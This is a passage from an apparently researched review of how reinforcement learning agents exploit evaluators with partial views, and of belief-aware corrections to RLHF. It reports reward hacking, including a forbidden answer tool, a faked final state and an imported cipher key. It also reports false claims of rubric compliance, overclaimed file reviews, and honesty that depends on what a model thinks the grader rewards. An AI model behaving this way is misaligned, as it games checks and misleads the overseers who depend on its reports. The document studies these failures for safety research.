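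In the baseline condition, the agent lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained a point for reaching any other goal. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts outside it. Suppose a ghost outside oversight is two steps away and the diamond is four, and each step reduces the value of a later reward by 3%, as in the study's scoring. The diamond is worth 0.97⁴ = 0.885. The ghost appears to be worth 0.97² = 0.941 but is really worth −0.941. Choosing the ghost over the diamond raises the agent's apparent return by 0.056 and lowers its true return by 1.826. This evaluator never underestimates anything, so the case is deceptive inflation without overjustification.

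Anyone who tested this agent only on squares under oversight would have found it well behaved. Discarding the episodes that the evaluator couldn't judge didn't help either, because an agent trained on the rest failed to learn the task however long it trained. When Cloud and colleagues instead discarded episodes at random, with every outcome visible, the agent did eventually learn, so the problem was which episodes were missing, not just how many. Their own method used the judged episodes to train separate parts of the network for the two goals, then used only the part trained for the diamond. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

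### Agents judged on a screenshot

Computer-use agents operate a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Checking their work by hand is slow, so developers increasingly leave it to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent with such an evaluator. The evaluator received the instruction and the final screenshot and answered yes or no, while the agent saw every screen along the way. If the agent had deleted the wrong file at the tenth step and the final screenshot showed no sign of it, the evaluator could not have detected the deletion.

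The evaluator made many mistakes. On Linux it rejected 52% of the tasks that the agent had completed and accepted 25% of those it had failed. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated these rates on a separate set of tasks and used them to correct the reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m).

The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, f is the share of failed tasks that the evaluator accepts, and m is the share of completed tasks that it rejects. With the Linux rates, a yes scores about 3.3 and a no about −1.1. On average, completed tasks then score 1 and failed tasks score 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator.

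The table shows how often the agent truly succeeded when Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate version for each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Training on the corrected reward raised real success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent and 5.1 over training on raw verdicts. When all three systems shared one version of the correction, it added only about 1.6 points. Real success rose even with raw verdicts, so the study shows ordinary error in the verdicts. Inflation may also have occurred, but detecting it would require a record of how the rate of false acceptances changed during training. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this rate could shift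 as the agent improves.

Their correction would not prevent inflation, because it assumes that a failed task has the same chance of passing whatever the agent did. An agent that discovered a screen that always fools the evaluator would receive a reward of 3.3 every time. Sumyk and Kosovan note that rescaling rewards like this makes no difference in expectation to their type of learning algorithm, so the measured gains probably come from steadier learning on limited data.

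Training on a similar evaluator went much worse in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a robot had to assemble a nut and a vision-language model supplied the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. This is inflation, because the policy learned to exploit moments when the evaluator reported success too early. The desktop agents may have done better because they already succeeded some of the time, so training had real successes to reinforce. The robot never succeeded, so it could learn only from the evaluator's false positives.

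Evaluators also trust an agent's own account over what is on the screen. *OSReward* (2026), which tests automatic judges of computer-use agents, includes a task that required the agent to run a particular command. The command never appeared in the terminal, but a judge believed the agent's narration instead. In a technical drawing task, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image, and a judge missed the failures because the agent then saved the file successfully. No agent in these examples trained on the judges' errors, but training could reinforce errors of this kind.

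One remedy is to ask the judge several times and accept only a unanimous yes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, reports that a system called ZeroGUI does this and that the method leads to far fewer false acceptances. Asking repeatedly can catch a careless reading of a screenshot, but it can't reveal what the screenshot doesn't show.

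### Agents judged on their answers

The largest measured shift comes from Li and colleagues, who trained three small language models to answer questions by searching the web. The reward depended on the final answer, and the environment also contained a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. Training raised the models' use of this tool from less than 1% of cases to more than 99%. The share of questions they answered correctly without the tool fell to zero, from between 16% and 33% depending on the model.

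This is inflation, and the agent had the missing information, since its own record contained the forbidden call. The three models disguised what they had done in only 5% to 15% of cases, by presenting the answer as the result of an ordinary search. A disguise would not have increased the reward, which did not depend on the steps. Li and colleagues planted the shortcut, so the result shows how completely a model can learn to use one in training, but not how often shortcuts exist in real tasks.

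They write that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their environments, but their figures support this only for the search task. In a role-playing task, the agent had made a mistake or was pursuing a secret aim, and a user asked about it. Training raised the rate of deception from 88% to 93% in one model, but lowered it from 81% to 77% in another and from 69% to 31% in the largest. In a shopping task, the models already used restricted tools before training. Afterwards they used them less often per purchase, but still almost never succeeded without them.

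An agent may also reason explicitly about what its evaluator checks. *Tmax* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to work in a computer terminal. In one test, it had to process financial documents but could not find the original files. It reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state" and created that state by hand. In another, it was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the key from the cipher's own code, which it described as cheating. The evaluation caught both attempts and scored them zero, but they would have been inflation if they had worked. A light check of the main test runs found only these two clear cases.

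### Agents judged on their own reports

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge model scored answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. As reinforcement learning went on, the trained model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers then had a judge regrade the suspect answers by quoting the passage that met each requirement. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The original judge could see the complete answers, so the inflated scores came from unsupported claims and not from anything hidden from it.

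Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in a system that invents programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills that each required. The aim was to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. The first model began to put comments at the top of simple programs that described them as needing advanced techniques, and the labelling model copied these descriptions, so the collection looked varied when it wasn't. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the labelling model, so in this case the evaluator was more accurate with less information.

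Agents in wide use also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. They told each agent to say how it had scoped its review, then compared its final report with the log of what it had opened. Their standard was lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

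By that standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A user who sees only the report will therefore overestimate the work, although the agent's record shows what it skipped. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

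Smyth and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't show that training caused the false reports. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer by comparing early and late stages of reinforcement learning in the line of models that led to OpenAI's o3. The researchers made some copies of each model believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty. They made other copies believe that the grader rewarded honesty while leadership demanded finishing the task. These beliefs made little difference to the early model's honesty but much more to the late model's. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises in only 9% of cases. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a log to succeed, showed the same pattern.

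This experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model might keep its promises only while it believes someone is grading honesty, much as the agent in the grid avoided only the ghosts that were under oversight. The experiment did not test inflation, however, because it did not restrict what any evaluator could see.

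### Few measurements of overjustification

None of these experiments measures overjustification, and the simulations by Lang and colleagues remain the only clear measured cases. This may be partly because researchers look for failures that evaluators approved. An overjustifying agent often does the task properly but sacrifices too much to do it, so its work looks diligent. To detect the problem, researchers have to show that a better policy existed and that the evaluator would have undervalued it.

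The nearest evidence concerns mathematical solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model learned to write solutions that another, usually smaller, model could check. When the two models were the same size, the solver performed strongly but its solutions were hard to follow. A model trained to be correct and checkable at the same time can also lose accuracy, which is known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) left the solving model unchanged and trained a second model to translate finished solutions into a form that is easier to check. This made the solutions more legible without reducing accuracy. The paper adds that the original loss may have had another cause, because the earlier type of training gave the model no room to reason before it wrote its proof.

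The legibility tax resembles overjustification in that real performance falls as the work becomes easier to check. But the checking model receives the whole solution, so nothing is hidden from it, and a loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that an evaluator underestimated performance less.

Computer-use agents would be a good place to look for this kind of exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes SmartSnap, a system that trains agents to complete a task and capture screenshots that prove it. This helps the evaluator, but it also trains agents to take extra actions to produce evidence, like the robot that carries a porcelain plate out of the kitchen to show that it is clean. The evaluator used by Sumyk and Kosovan unintentionally creates a similar incentive. It rejected more than half of the completed tasks on Linux, so an agent could gain by taking extra steps to leave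 proof on the last screen. A researcher could compare how many of these steps that agent takes, and any damage they do, with the results for an agent trained on the true outcome.

### Effects hidden from the agent as well

None of these studies tests a harmful side effect that the agent could not perceive. In the grid, the agent saw which square held the ghost. The models that altered a file or called a forbidden tool took those hidden actions themselves. Sumyk and Kosovan's agent and evaluator both relied on the screen, so neither could have detected a change that never appeared there, but the experiment measured only whether the agent completed its task.

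The closest case comes from work by Klissarov and colleagues in 2024, as retold by Dharna and colleagues. An agent learning to play NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The reward function checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent on the screen. The agent learned to stay on the first level and kill and eat a monster called a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance at random, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% this way.

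The display misled the reward function, and the agent was playing from the same display. Neither could tell from it what the monster really was, though the agent had a clue because it had just eaten the mold. The display hid a false success rather than damage, so even this case doesn't test a side effect that nobody observes. Klissarov and colleagues found the trick only when they examined the agent's actions in apparently successful games.

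## Can a model of the evaluator's beliefs correct the feedback?

One possible remedy for deceptive inflation and overjustification is to treat an evaluator's approval as feedback on what they believed the agent did, instead of what it actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Patrick Forré, illustrates this with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If developers know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can take the approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward the hand for real grasps.

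Lang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a small change to RLHF for the case where the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly. Training still fits a reward for every state to the evaluator's comparisons, but each predicted comparison now uses returns averaged over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened, weighted by the evaluator's probabilities. Training therefore searches for rewards that would lead a person with those beliefs to make those choices.

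Suppose the floor robot has a moisture sensor in the flat below, and its evaluator sees only the video and puts the chance of seepage at 5% instead of 20%. Slow cleaning is worth 8, and the fast video looks worth 8.5. Standard RLHF gives every fast cleaning a return of 8.5, with or without seepage. A belief-aware system instead writes

0.95 × (return without seepage) + 0.05 × (return with seepage) = 8.5.

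If the evaluator has also given a value of −20 to a clip that shows the ruined ceiling, the equation gives 10 for fast cleaning without seepage. The robot then trains in a world where the solvent seeps 20% of the time, finds that fast cleaning averages 4, and learns to clean slowly despite the evaluator's mistake about the odds.

Without the clip of the ceiling, the equation has two unknowns. Returns of 10 and −20 fit it, but so do 8 and 18, which make seepage the best outcome. With the second pair, fast cleaning averages 10, and the robot learns the harmful method. More comparisons of the same video would repeat the equation.

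### What the feedback leaves open

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues describes exactly which returns remain possible after unlimited comparisons. It combines two restrictions.

A change to the returns has no effect on the feedback if it raises the returns of some courses of events and lowers those of others that look the same to the evaluator, by amounts that cancel when weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. For example, if the evaluator gives two such courses of events probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, changing their returns from 10 and −20 to 8 and 18 has no effect, because 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 38 = 0. Let B be the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events. The changes that cancel in every row form the *kernel* of B, written ker B.

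The other restriction is that returns are sums of rewards for single states. If two courses of events pass through the same state, both of their returns include its reward, so the returns can't vary independently. Let Γ be the table that turns a list of state rewards into returns. The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some list of state rewards can produce.

The *ambiguity* is the overlap of the two, ker B ∩ im Γ. The theorem states that a return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when

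G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant.

We can infer from the evaluator's choices how good each observation looks, up to a constant. If every observation looks equally good under G̃ and G, up to that constant, then their difference, after removing the constant, averages to zero under every belief, so it is in ker B. Both are sums of state rewards, so their difference is also a sum of state rewards and is in im Γ. Conversely, adding an element of ker B ∩ im Γ to G doesn't change how good any observation looks.

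Unlike the constant, an element of the ambiguity can change which policy is best, because it changes some returns relative to others. The ambiguity is therefore more serious than *potential shaping*, a previously known ambiguity that shifts reward between steps but changes all returns by the same constant, if at all.

There is no ambiguity if the evaluator sees everything. When observations are deterministic and two sequences of events look alike, there are fewer possible observations than sequences of events, so ker B contains nonzero elements. Only the structure of the rewards can then remove the ambiguity.

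Timing can be enough to determine the rewards of hidden states. Lang and colleagues describe two such states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose a camera cuts out, and the evaluator thinks a short gap means state X with probability 80% and state Y with probability 20%, while a longer gap makes them equally likely. The evaluator's feedback on the two gaps then gives two different equations for the rewards of X and Y, which together determine both.

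### Why ambiguity remains in Example A but not in Example B

In Example B, where the agent may install NumPy after Python, the log is the same whether the agent successfully installs NumPy with default logging or skips it. At a trust of 0.1, the evaluator rates this log 0.5 higher than Python alone. The training system can't use that figure without the value of Python alone, and no log shows unambiguously that only Python was installed.

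It can work this out from other logs. The evaluator can recognise an agent that does nothing, and one that tries to install NumPy without Python and fails. Comparing the feedback on these two shows that a failure lowers the return by 1. The evaluator can also recognise an agent that installs Python and then fails to install NumPy, so adding 1 to the feedback on that agent gives the value of Python alone. Since the evaluator gives a silent success a 10% chance, NumPy must add 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which is correct. The feedback therefore determines every return without ambiguity.

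The same reasoning fails in Example A, where the agent may install CUDA and hide any errors. An empty log can come from an agent that did nothing or from one that hid a failure, so the calculation has no fixed starting point. A logged success is also ambiguous, because it looks the same whether or not the agent took steps to hide errors.

Suppose the evaluator sees a logged success and thinks the agent is equally likely to have used the error-hiding trick or not. The success has a true return of 11 either way, but returns of 21 with the trick and 1 without it also average 11, so they fit the feedback equally well. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −9. With the returns of 21 and 1, using the trick averages 6 and logging normally averages −1.5. An agent trained on those returns hides its errors, even though its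 training used a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

### A small experiment

Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware training on four cases where standard RLHF picks the wrong policy. They used the same kind of simulated evaluator as before and gave the training system the evaluator's exact beliefs. The reward model learned from all 28 pairs of distinct courses of events. The penalty for hiding a failure or for verbose logging was 1 in every case.

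| Case | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success 50%, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs normally |
| A: success 10%, suspicion 0.9 | Tries CUDA, logs normally | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| B: success 50%, trust 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
| B: success 50%, trust 0.1 | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

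Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory explains both successes in Example B, where the ambiguity vanishes, and the failure in Example A. But it also predicts ambiguity in the other Example A case, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The procedure happened to settle on harmless returns among the many that fitted the feedback. This wasn't chance variation between training runs, since all ten gave the same result.

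The experiment shows that the correction can work when someone supplies the right beliefs. With human evaluators, a developer would have to estimate them.

Even when the correction succeeds, evaluators can still prefer the worse agent. In the Example A case where the corrected agent stops after the drivers, the suspicious evaluator would still have rated the needless attempt higher. If a company let such evaluators choose between the two finished agents, they would pick the one that makes the needless attempt. Belief-aware training therefore helps only if developers trust the inferred returns over the evaluators' verdict.

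### Errors in the assumed beliefs

Theorem 5.4 covers the case where developers know the evaluator's beliefs only approximately. If the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, and therefore in the value of any policy. The bound on these errors is proportional to the error in the beliefs and to the size of the true returns. It also includes a factor that can become very large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish one return function from another.

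Example B shows how much that factor can matter. At a true trust of 0.1, a training system that assumed 0.12 would infer that NumPy adds 0.5 / 0.12, or about 4.2, and would still choose default logging. If it assumed 0.13, it would infer about 3.8. Default logging would then appear to be worth 1.42, less than verbose logging's 1.5, and the overjustification would return. At a true trust of 0.9, an error of the same size would not change the choice.

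The theorem doesn't apply when some ambiguity remains, and belief-aware training can then do worse than standard RLHF. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first two look alike to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while the third looks different and is worth 2. An evaluator who can't tell the first two apart still values both correctly, so standard RLHF picks the third action. But if the evaluator thinks the first two are equally likely, returns of 5 and −3 fit the feedback as well as 1 and 1, because both pairs average 1. A belief-aware system that happened to settle on 5 and −3 would choose the first action and get a return of 1 instead of 2.

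The researchers suggest looking for learning methods that favour safe returns among those that fit the feedback, or that act cautiously when several fit. But caution needs a limit. Suppose an agent in Example A judged each plan by the worst return that fits the feedback, with no bound on the size of rewards. Five of the six plans that Lang and colleagues list would look infinitely bad. The agent would choose the sixth, which is to try installing CUDA without the drivers. This always fails, but the plan's value is certain because the failure always appears in the log.

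### Beliefs about features

All of this treats a belief as a probability for every possible course of events. Nobody thinks that way about a long computer log, and no developer could write such a belief down. Lang and Forré replace it with beliefs about *features*, which are general properties such as "this code has a security flaw". Each course of events has a true strength for each feature, and each observation leads the evaluator to believe in certain strengths. The evaluator also gives each feature a weight, positive or negative. Then

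- the true return is the sum of true strength × weight over all features, and
- the evaluator's score is the sum of believed strength × weight.

The same weights appear in both sums. A training system can therefore infer the weights from the scores and the believed strengths, then apply them to the true strengths. (The main theory assumes that evaluators give numerical scores, although an appendix treats comparisons.)

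In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator judges blocks of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They approve a valid block without noticing its security flaw. If they never notice a flaw in any block, the training system can't infer the weight of flaws from the feedback, and a reward for introducing flaws would fit that feedback perfectly. Adding one block where they do notice a flaw solves the problem. If they score that block −4 and the block with the unnoticed flaw 1, and the two otherwise look the same to them, a flaw must have a weight of −5. The training system can then lower the approved block's score from 1 to −4.

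Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that a model is complete if the true feature strengths of every course of events can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths that the evaluator believed in. This condition can hold even if the evaluator misreads many observations, as long as their beliefs vary enough across the whole set.

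Knowledge about the evaluator's values can make up for missing observations. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, and the evaluator watches from below, so they can't tell the upper row from the lower. Their feedback can't rule out a reward of 1 for pressing the button in one arrangement and −1 for pressing it in the mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if the developers know that the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored and that only pressing the button can earn a reward.

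### Covering models, and a plan to build one

A developer doesn't know the evaluator's true list of features either, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every pairing of true returns and evaluator's scores that the true model can produce. A covering model may use quite different features and many more of them. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that if a covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the evaluator's scores yield the true returns. Because of its extra flexibility, a covering model may have more ambiguity than the true model, and it never has less.

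They propose to build covering models from *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks:

1. A capable model reads the complete record of what the agent did. The numbers that it computes internally, its *activations*, serve as the true feature strengths.
2. A second model reads only what the evaluator saw. Its activations stand in for the evaluator's beliefs, so it should miss whatever the evaluator misses.
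3. The developers fit one weight to each activation of the second model, so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's scores.
4. They apply the same weights to the first model's activations and train the agent on the result.

For this to work, a single fixed linear formula must translate both models' activations into the evaluator's features, though nobody has to find it. Lang and Forré find it encouraging that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features people can interpret, use a linear translation of this kind.

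They describe the second model as the most speculative part of the plan and suggest three ways to obtain it. If the evaluator only lacks information, the developers can reuse the first model and show it only what the evaluator saw. This is standard RLHF, except that the reward model doesn't see the complete record until after it has learned the weights. If the evaluator also fails to understand what they see, the developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

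A prompt might change what the model writes without changing its activations. According to the paper, researchers can sometimes read the truth from a model's activations even while it outputs something false. In the code example, if the second model registered the flaw that the evaluator missed, it would represent both blocks as equally flawed, even though the evaluator scored one 1 and the other −4. The best single prediction for both scores is their average, −1.5. If an unflawed valid block scores 1, the agent would learn a weight of −2.5 for a flaw, half the correct −5.

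No published work seems to have tested this plan. Lang and Forré left experiments to future work and suggested starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, then varying how much those evaluators can see. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* is the nearest later work. It also fits rewards to beliefs about a hidden state, but those beliefs come from a learned model of the world, not from a reconstruction of what an evaluator thought. The paper traces how errors in the world model pass into the beliefs, then into the features of each course of events, and finally into the reward. Errors in a model of the evaluator could spread in a similar way.

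### Who knows what the evaluator believes?

The main objection to belief-aware training is that someone must know the evaluator's beliefs and the possible states of the world. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs differ and that people don't form beliefs about the whole state.

Developers can't infer the evaluator's beliefs from the feedback alone. Suppose an evaluator scores the robot's fast cleaning at 8.5, and fast cleaning without seepage is worth 10. They may think seepage has a 5% chance and would lower that value by 30, or that it has a 30% chance and would lower it by 5. Both beliefs give a score of 8.5. At the real chance of 20%, fast cleaning is worth 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the robot should clean slowly in the first and fast in the second. To find out which case applies, the developers need other evidence, such as the evaluator's own account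 of what they think happened.

The 2025 proposal answers part of the objection, because the second model stands in for the evaluator's features and beliefs and nobody has to write them down. But developers still need to check that this model misses what the evaluator misses, which requires independent evidence of the evaluator's beliefs. Theorem 5.4 tolerates small errors in the beliefs, but Lang and Forré have no equivalent guarantee for models that only approximately cover the true one.

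The proposal also needs no explicit list of possible states, as long as the first model's activations contain every feature that matters. For that, the model must receive a complete record and interpret it correctly. If the record is missing something, the activations represent another set of beliefs that may be mistaken, and the paper leaves this case to future theory.

Completeness also requires that, for every harmful feature that can occur, the evaluator sometimes believes it is present. This condition matters a great deal for side effects, though it is much weaker than requiring the evaluator to notice every instance. The observations can be simulated scenes, so a developer could show the evaluator a ruined ceiling without ruining one, but someone has to think of showing it.

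General features make this easier, because a weight learned from one kind of harm can carry over to another. If the owner of the robot that mops with the altered polish has objected to dead birds in another clip, a feature such as "animals die" could extend the penalty to fish. But the first model would still have to recognise that the polish killed the fish, and neither the robot's record nor the bottle's label contains any sign of that.

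## What can feedback teach an agent about an effect only the evaluator can see?

Belief-aware training is meant for agents whose records contain what the evaluator missed. In the reverse case, the evaluator knows of a harm that the agent can't perceive, as when the robot vacuum smeared faeces around the house and only its owner could tell. The evaluator's judgements are sound, but the agent may not be able to tell which situations they apply to.

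### Learning an average

Researchers call this problem *aliasing*. Several states of the world look the same to the agent, so it has to treat them alike. Suppose the floor robot works throughout a large building where some rooms lie above a flat and others above solid ground. Only the evaluator knows which rooms are above a flat. In those rooms, fast cleaning has a 20% chance of doing damage worth 30, so an evaluator who judges the risk correctly gives it a penalty of 6. Elsewhere the penalty is 0. The robot therefore receives two different penalties for the same action in what looks like the same kind of room, and the single penalty that fits them best is their average.

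If 40% of the rooms lie above a flat, the average penalty is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Fast cleaning then looks worth 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, less than the slow method's 8, so the robot cleans slowly everywhere. If 30% do, the average penalty is 1.8 and fast cleaning looks worth 8.2, so the robot cleans fast everywhere.

| Rooms above a flat | Average penalty | What the robot does | Average value per room | Value if the robot could tell rooms apart |
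|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | Always cleans fast | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 2.4 | Always cleans slowly | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The robot switches methods when the average penalty equals 2, the difference in cleaning value between the two methods. This happens when one third of the rooms are above a flat. If the share is slightly lower, the robot damages as many ceilings as one that received no feedback. If it is slightly higher, the robot damages none but loses 2 in cleaning value in every room where the fast method would have been safe. More feedback doesn't help because it only makes the robot's estimate of the average penalty more precise.

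The average also depends on the building where the robot learned it. If the robot learned a penalty of 1.8 in this building and then moved to a tower block with a flat under every room, it would keep cleaning fast, even though the right penalty there is 6.

### Learning a penalty and replanning

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, designed their learned penalty for agents that may observe nothing of a side effect except the penalty itself. Their longer 2022 paper, which introduced the box and the rug, compares several kinds of feedback:

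- With *random queries*, the agent picks situations and actions at random and receives the exact penalty for each.
- With *approval*, the evaluator only accepts or rejects the randomly chosen actions. A strict evaluator rejects anything harmful, and a lenient one rejects only severe harm.
- With *corrections*, the evaluator watches the agent work, stops it when it is about to do harm, and names an acceptable action.
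- With *demonstrations*, the evaluator does the task, and the agent assumes that its own plan is harmful wherever it differs.

The agent can also explore on its own, preferably in a simulator that supplies the penalties. Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't show how bad an action is, so the agent gives every rejected action the largest penalty in the problem. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the penalty for actions nobody has judged.

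The *slack* is how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid harm when it replans its task. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues compute the difference between the best task performance with every action available and the best with the harmful actions disabled.

In a building with 100 rooms, 40 of them above a flat, cleaning every room fast scores 1,000 for cleaning. With fast cleaning disabled above the flats, the best total is 60 × 10 + 40 × 8 = 920, so the slack is 80. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would use this slack to clean those 40 rooms slowly and would do no damage. A robot that couldn't would also have enough slack to clean 40 rooms slowly, but it would have to choose them at random, and on average only 16 would be above a flat.

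Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds, each a 15-by-15 grid. In one, the agent pushes a box and receives a penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing it over a surface that the box damages. In the other, the agent drives to a destination. Each move adds 2 to its score at low speed and 1 at high speed, and lower scores are better. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if it splashes a pedestrian. The agent could ask up to 7,000 questions.

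With random queries or strict approval, 500 questions were enough to reduce the harm substantially. Corrections needed the least feedback. Lenient approval left the mild harm in place because the evaluator never mentioned it. Even many demonstrations did not always reduce the harm, because they contained no information about situations the evaluator had avoided. Strict approval worked less well when every route did some damage, because it gave the agent no way to choose the lesser harm. For these cases the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task.

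*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) studies how an agent can choose between kinds of feedback. Its agent uses different kinds in different parts of the environment, and it reduced side effects efficiently in four simulated domains.

### When the agent lacks the feature

In all these successful tests, the agent had access to the features that determined the harm, such as the surface it was on or whether a puddle and a pedestrian were nearby. The 2020 paper explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with features in the agent's own model, though the model needn't be perfect.

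In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed those features, so the box-pushing agent learned its penalties only from whether it was pushing the box, and the driving agent only from its speed. With only this information, the feedback was contradictory, and both agents became worse at avoiding harm.

In the box-pushing case, if the agent predicts the same average penalty for every push, a detour around the rug will seem more harmful than the direct route over it, because the detour takes more pushes. The evaluator's objections to the dirty rug therefore give the agent another reason to cross it.

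An imperfect correlation can still recover much of the loss. Suppose the floor robot can tell floorboards from tiles, and each covers 50 of the 100 rooms. Thirty-five of the rooms with floorboards are above a flat, but only 5 of the tiled rooms are. The robot learns a penalty of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 for fast cleaning on floorboards and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on tiles, so it cleans the floorboards slowly and the tiles fast. Its average value per room rises from 8 to 8.7, out of a possible 9.2. The five flats below tiled rooms remain at risk, and feedback of this kind can't protect them.

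### Harm that depends on the past

Sometimes the agent perceives each step well enough but doesn't remember what it needs to. A passenger may tolerate one splash from a self-driving car but not a splash at every puddle. If the car doesn't count its splashes, it can't tell the tenth from the first. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving the agent a small learned memory.

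A *finite state controller* is a machine with a small number of nodes. After each step of the task, it moves to a node that depends on its current node and what just happened, so the node summarizes the past. At the end, it predicts whether the full sequence of events caused no harm, mild harm or severe harm. The researchers trained controllers on examples labeled with these outcomes. An eight-node controller trained on 75 box-pushing examples classified 91% of new ones correctly, and a seven-node controller trained on 300 driving examples classified 89% correctly. The agent then planned with the controller's current node as part of its state, under limits on both harm and lost task performance.

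Initially, the box-pushing agent did severe harm, defined as dirtying more than a quarter of the rug, in 95% of runs. The driving agent did severe harm in every run. With the controller and a slack of 20%, neither agent did any harm. The earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues left the rates of severe harm at about 95% for box pushing and 99% for driving.

Memory accounts for only part of that difference. The earlier method also failed in this study on harm that needed no memory, although it had worked in 2022 on somewhat different versions of the tasks. Srivastava and colleagues trace this failure to how the method divides the slack between steps. In one small example, the agent could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which would use exactly the total slack of 5. The earlier method allowed only 0.05 of this for any single step, so the agent could never wrap the box.

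A memory can only summarise what the agent perceived. The study assumes that someone supplies a function that translates each step into relevant facts, such as "puddle with pedestrians", and it leaves partial observability to future work. If the floor robot had registered climbing a flight of stairs, a memory of the climb could help it work out that there was a flat below, but it would have no such memory if someone had carried it upstairs while it was switched off.

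### Learning when to ask

An agent could learn where its own judgement is unreliable and ask for help there, instead of acting on an average. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn in a simulator and then work in a richer world. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road, the car can't tell an ambulance from any other vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

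They call a situation, as the agent perceives it, a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look that way to the agent. A single objection from the evaluator therefore proves that a situation is a blind spot, but approvals can't prove that it is safe, however many there are, because the next state that looks the same could be one where the action is unacceptable.

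In the building with 40 rooms above flats, a single objection would make every room a blind spot, and the robot would have to ask each time. The evaluator's answers would raise the average value per room from 8 to 9.2, so asking is still worthwhile as long as the burden of each question is less than 1.2. The robot can't get the same benefit by changing its policy, because any new rule would also apply to all the rooms.

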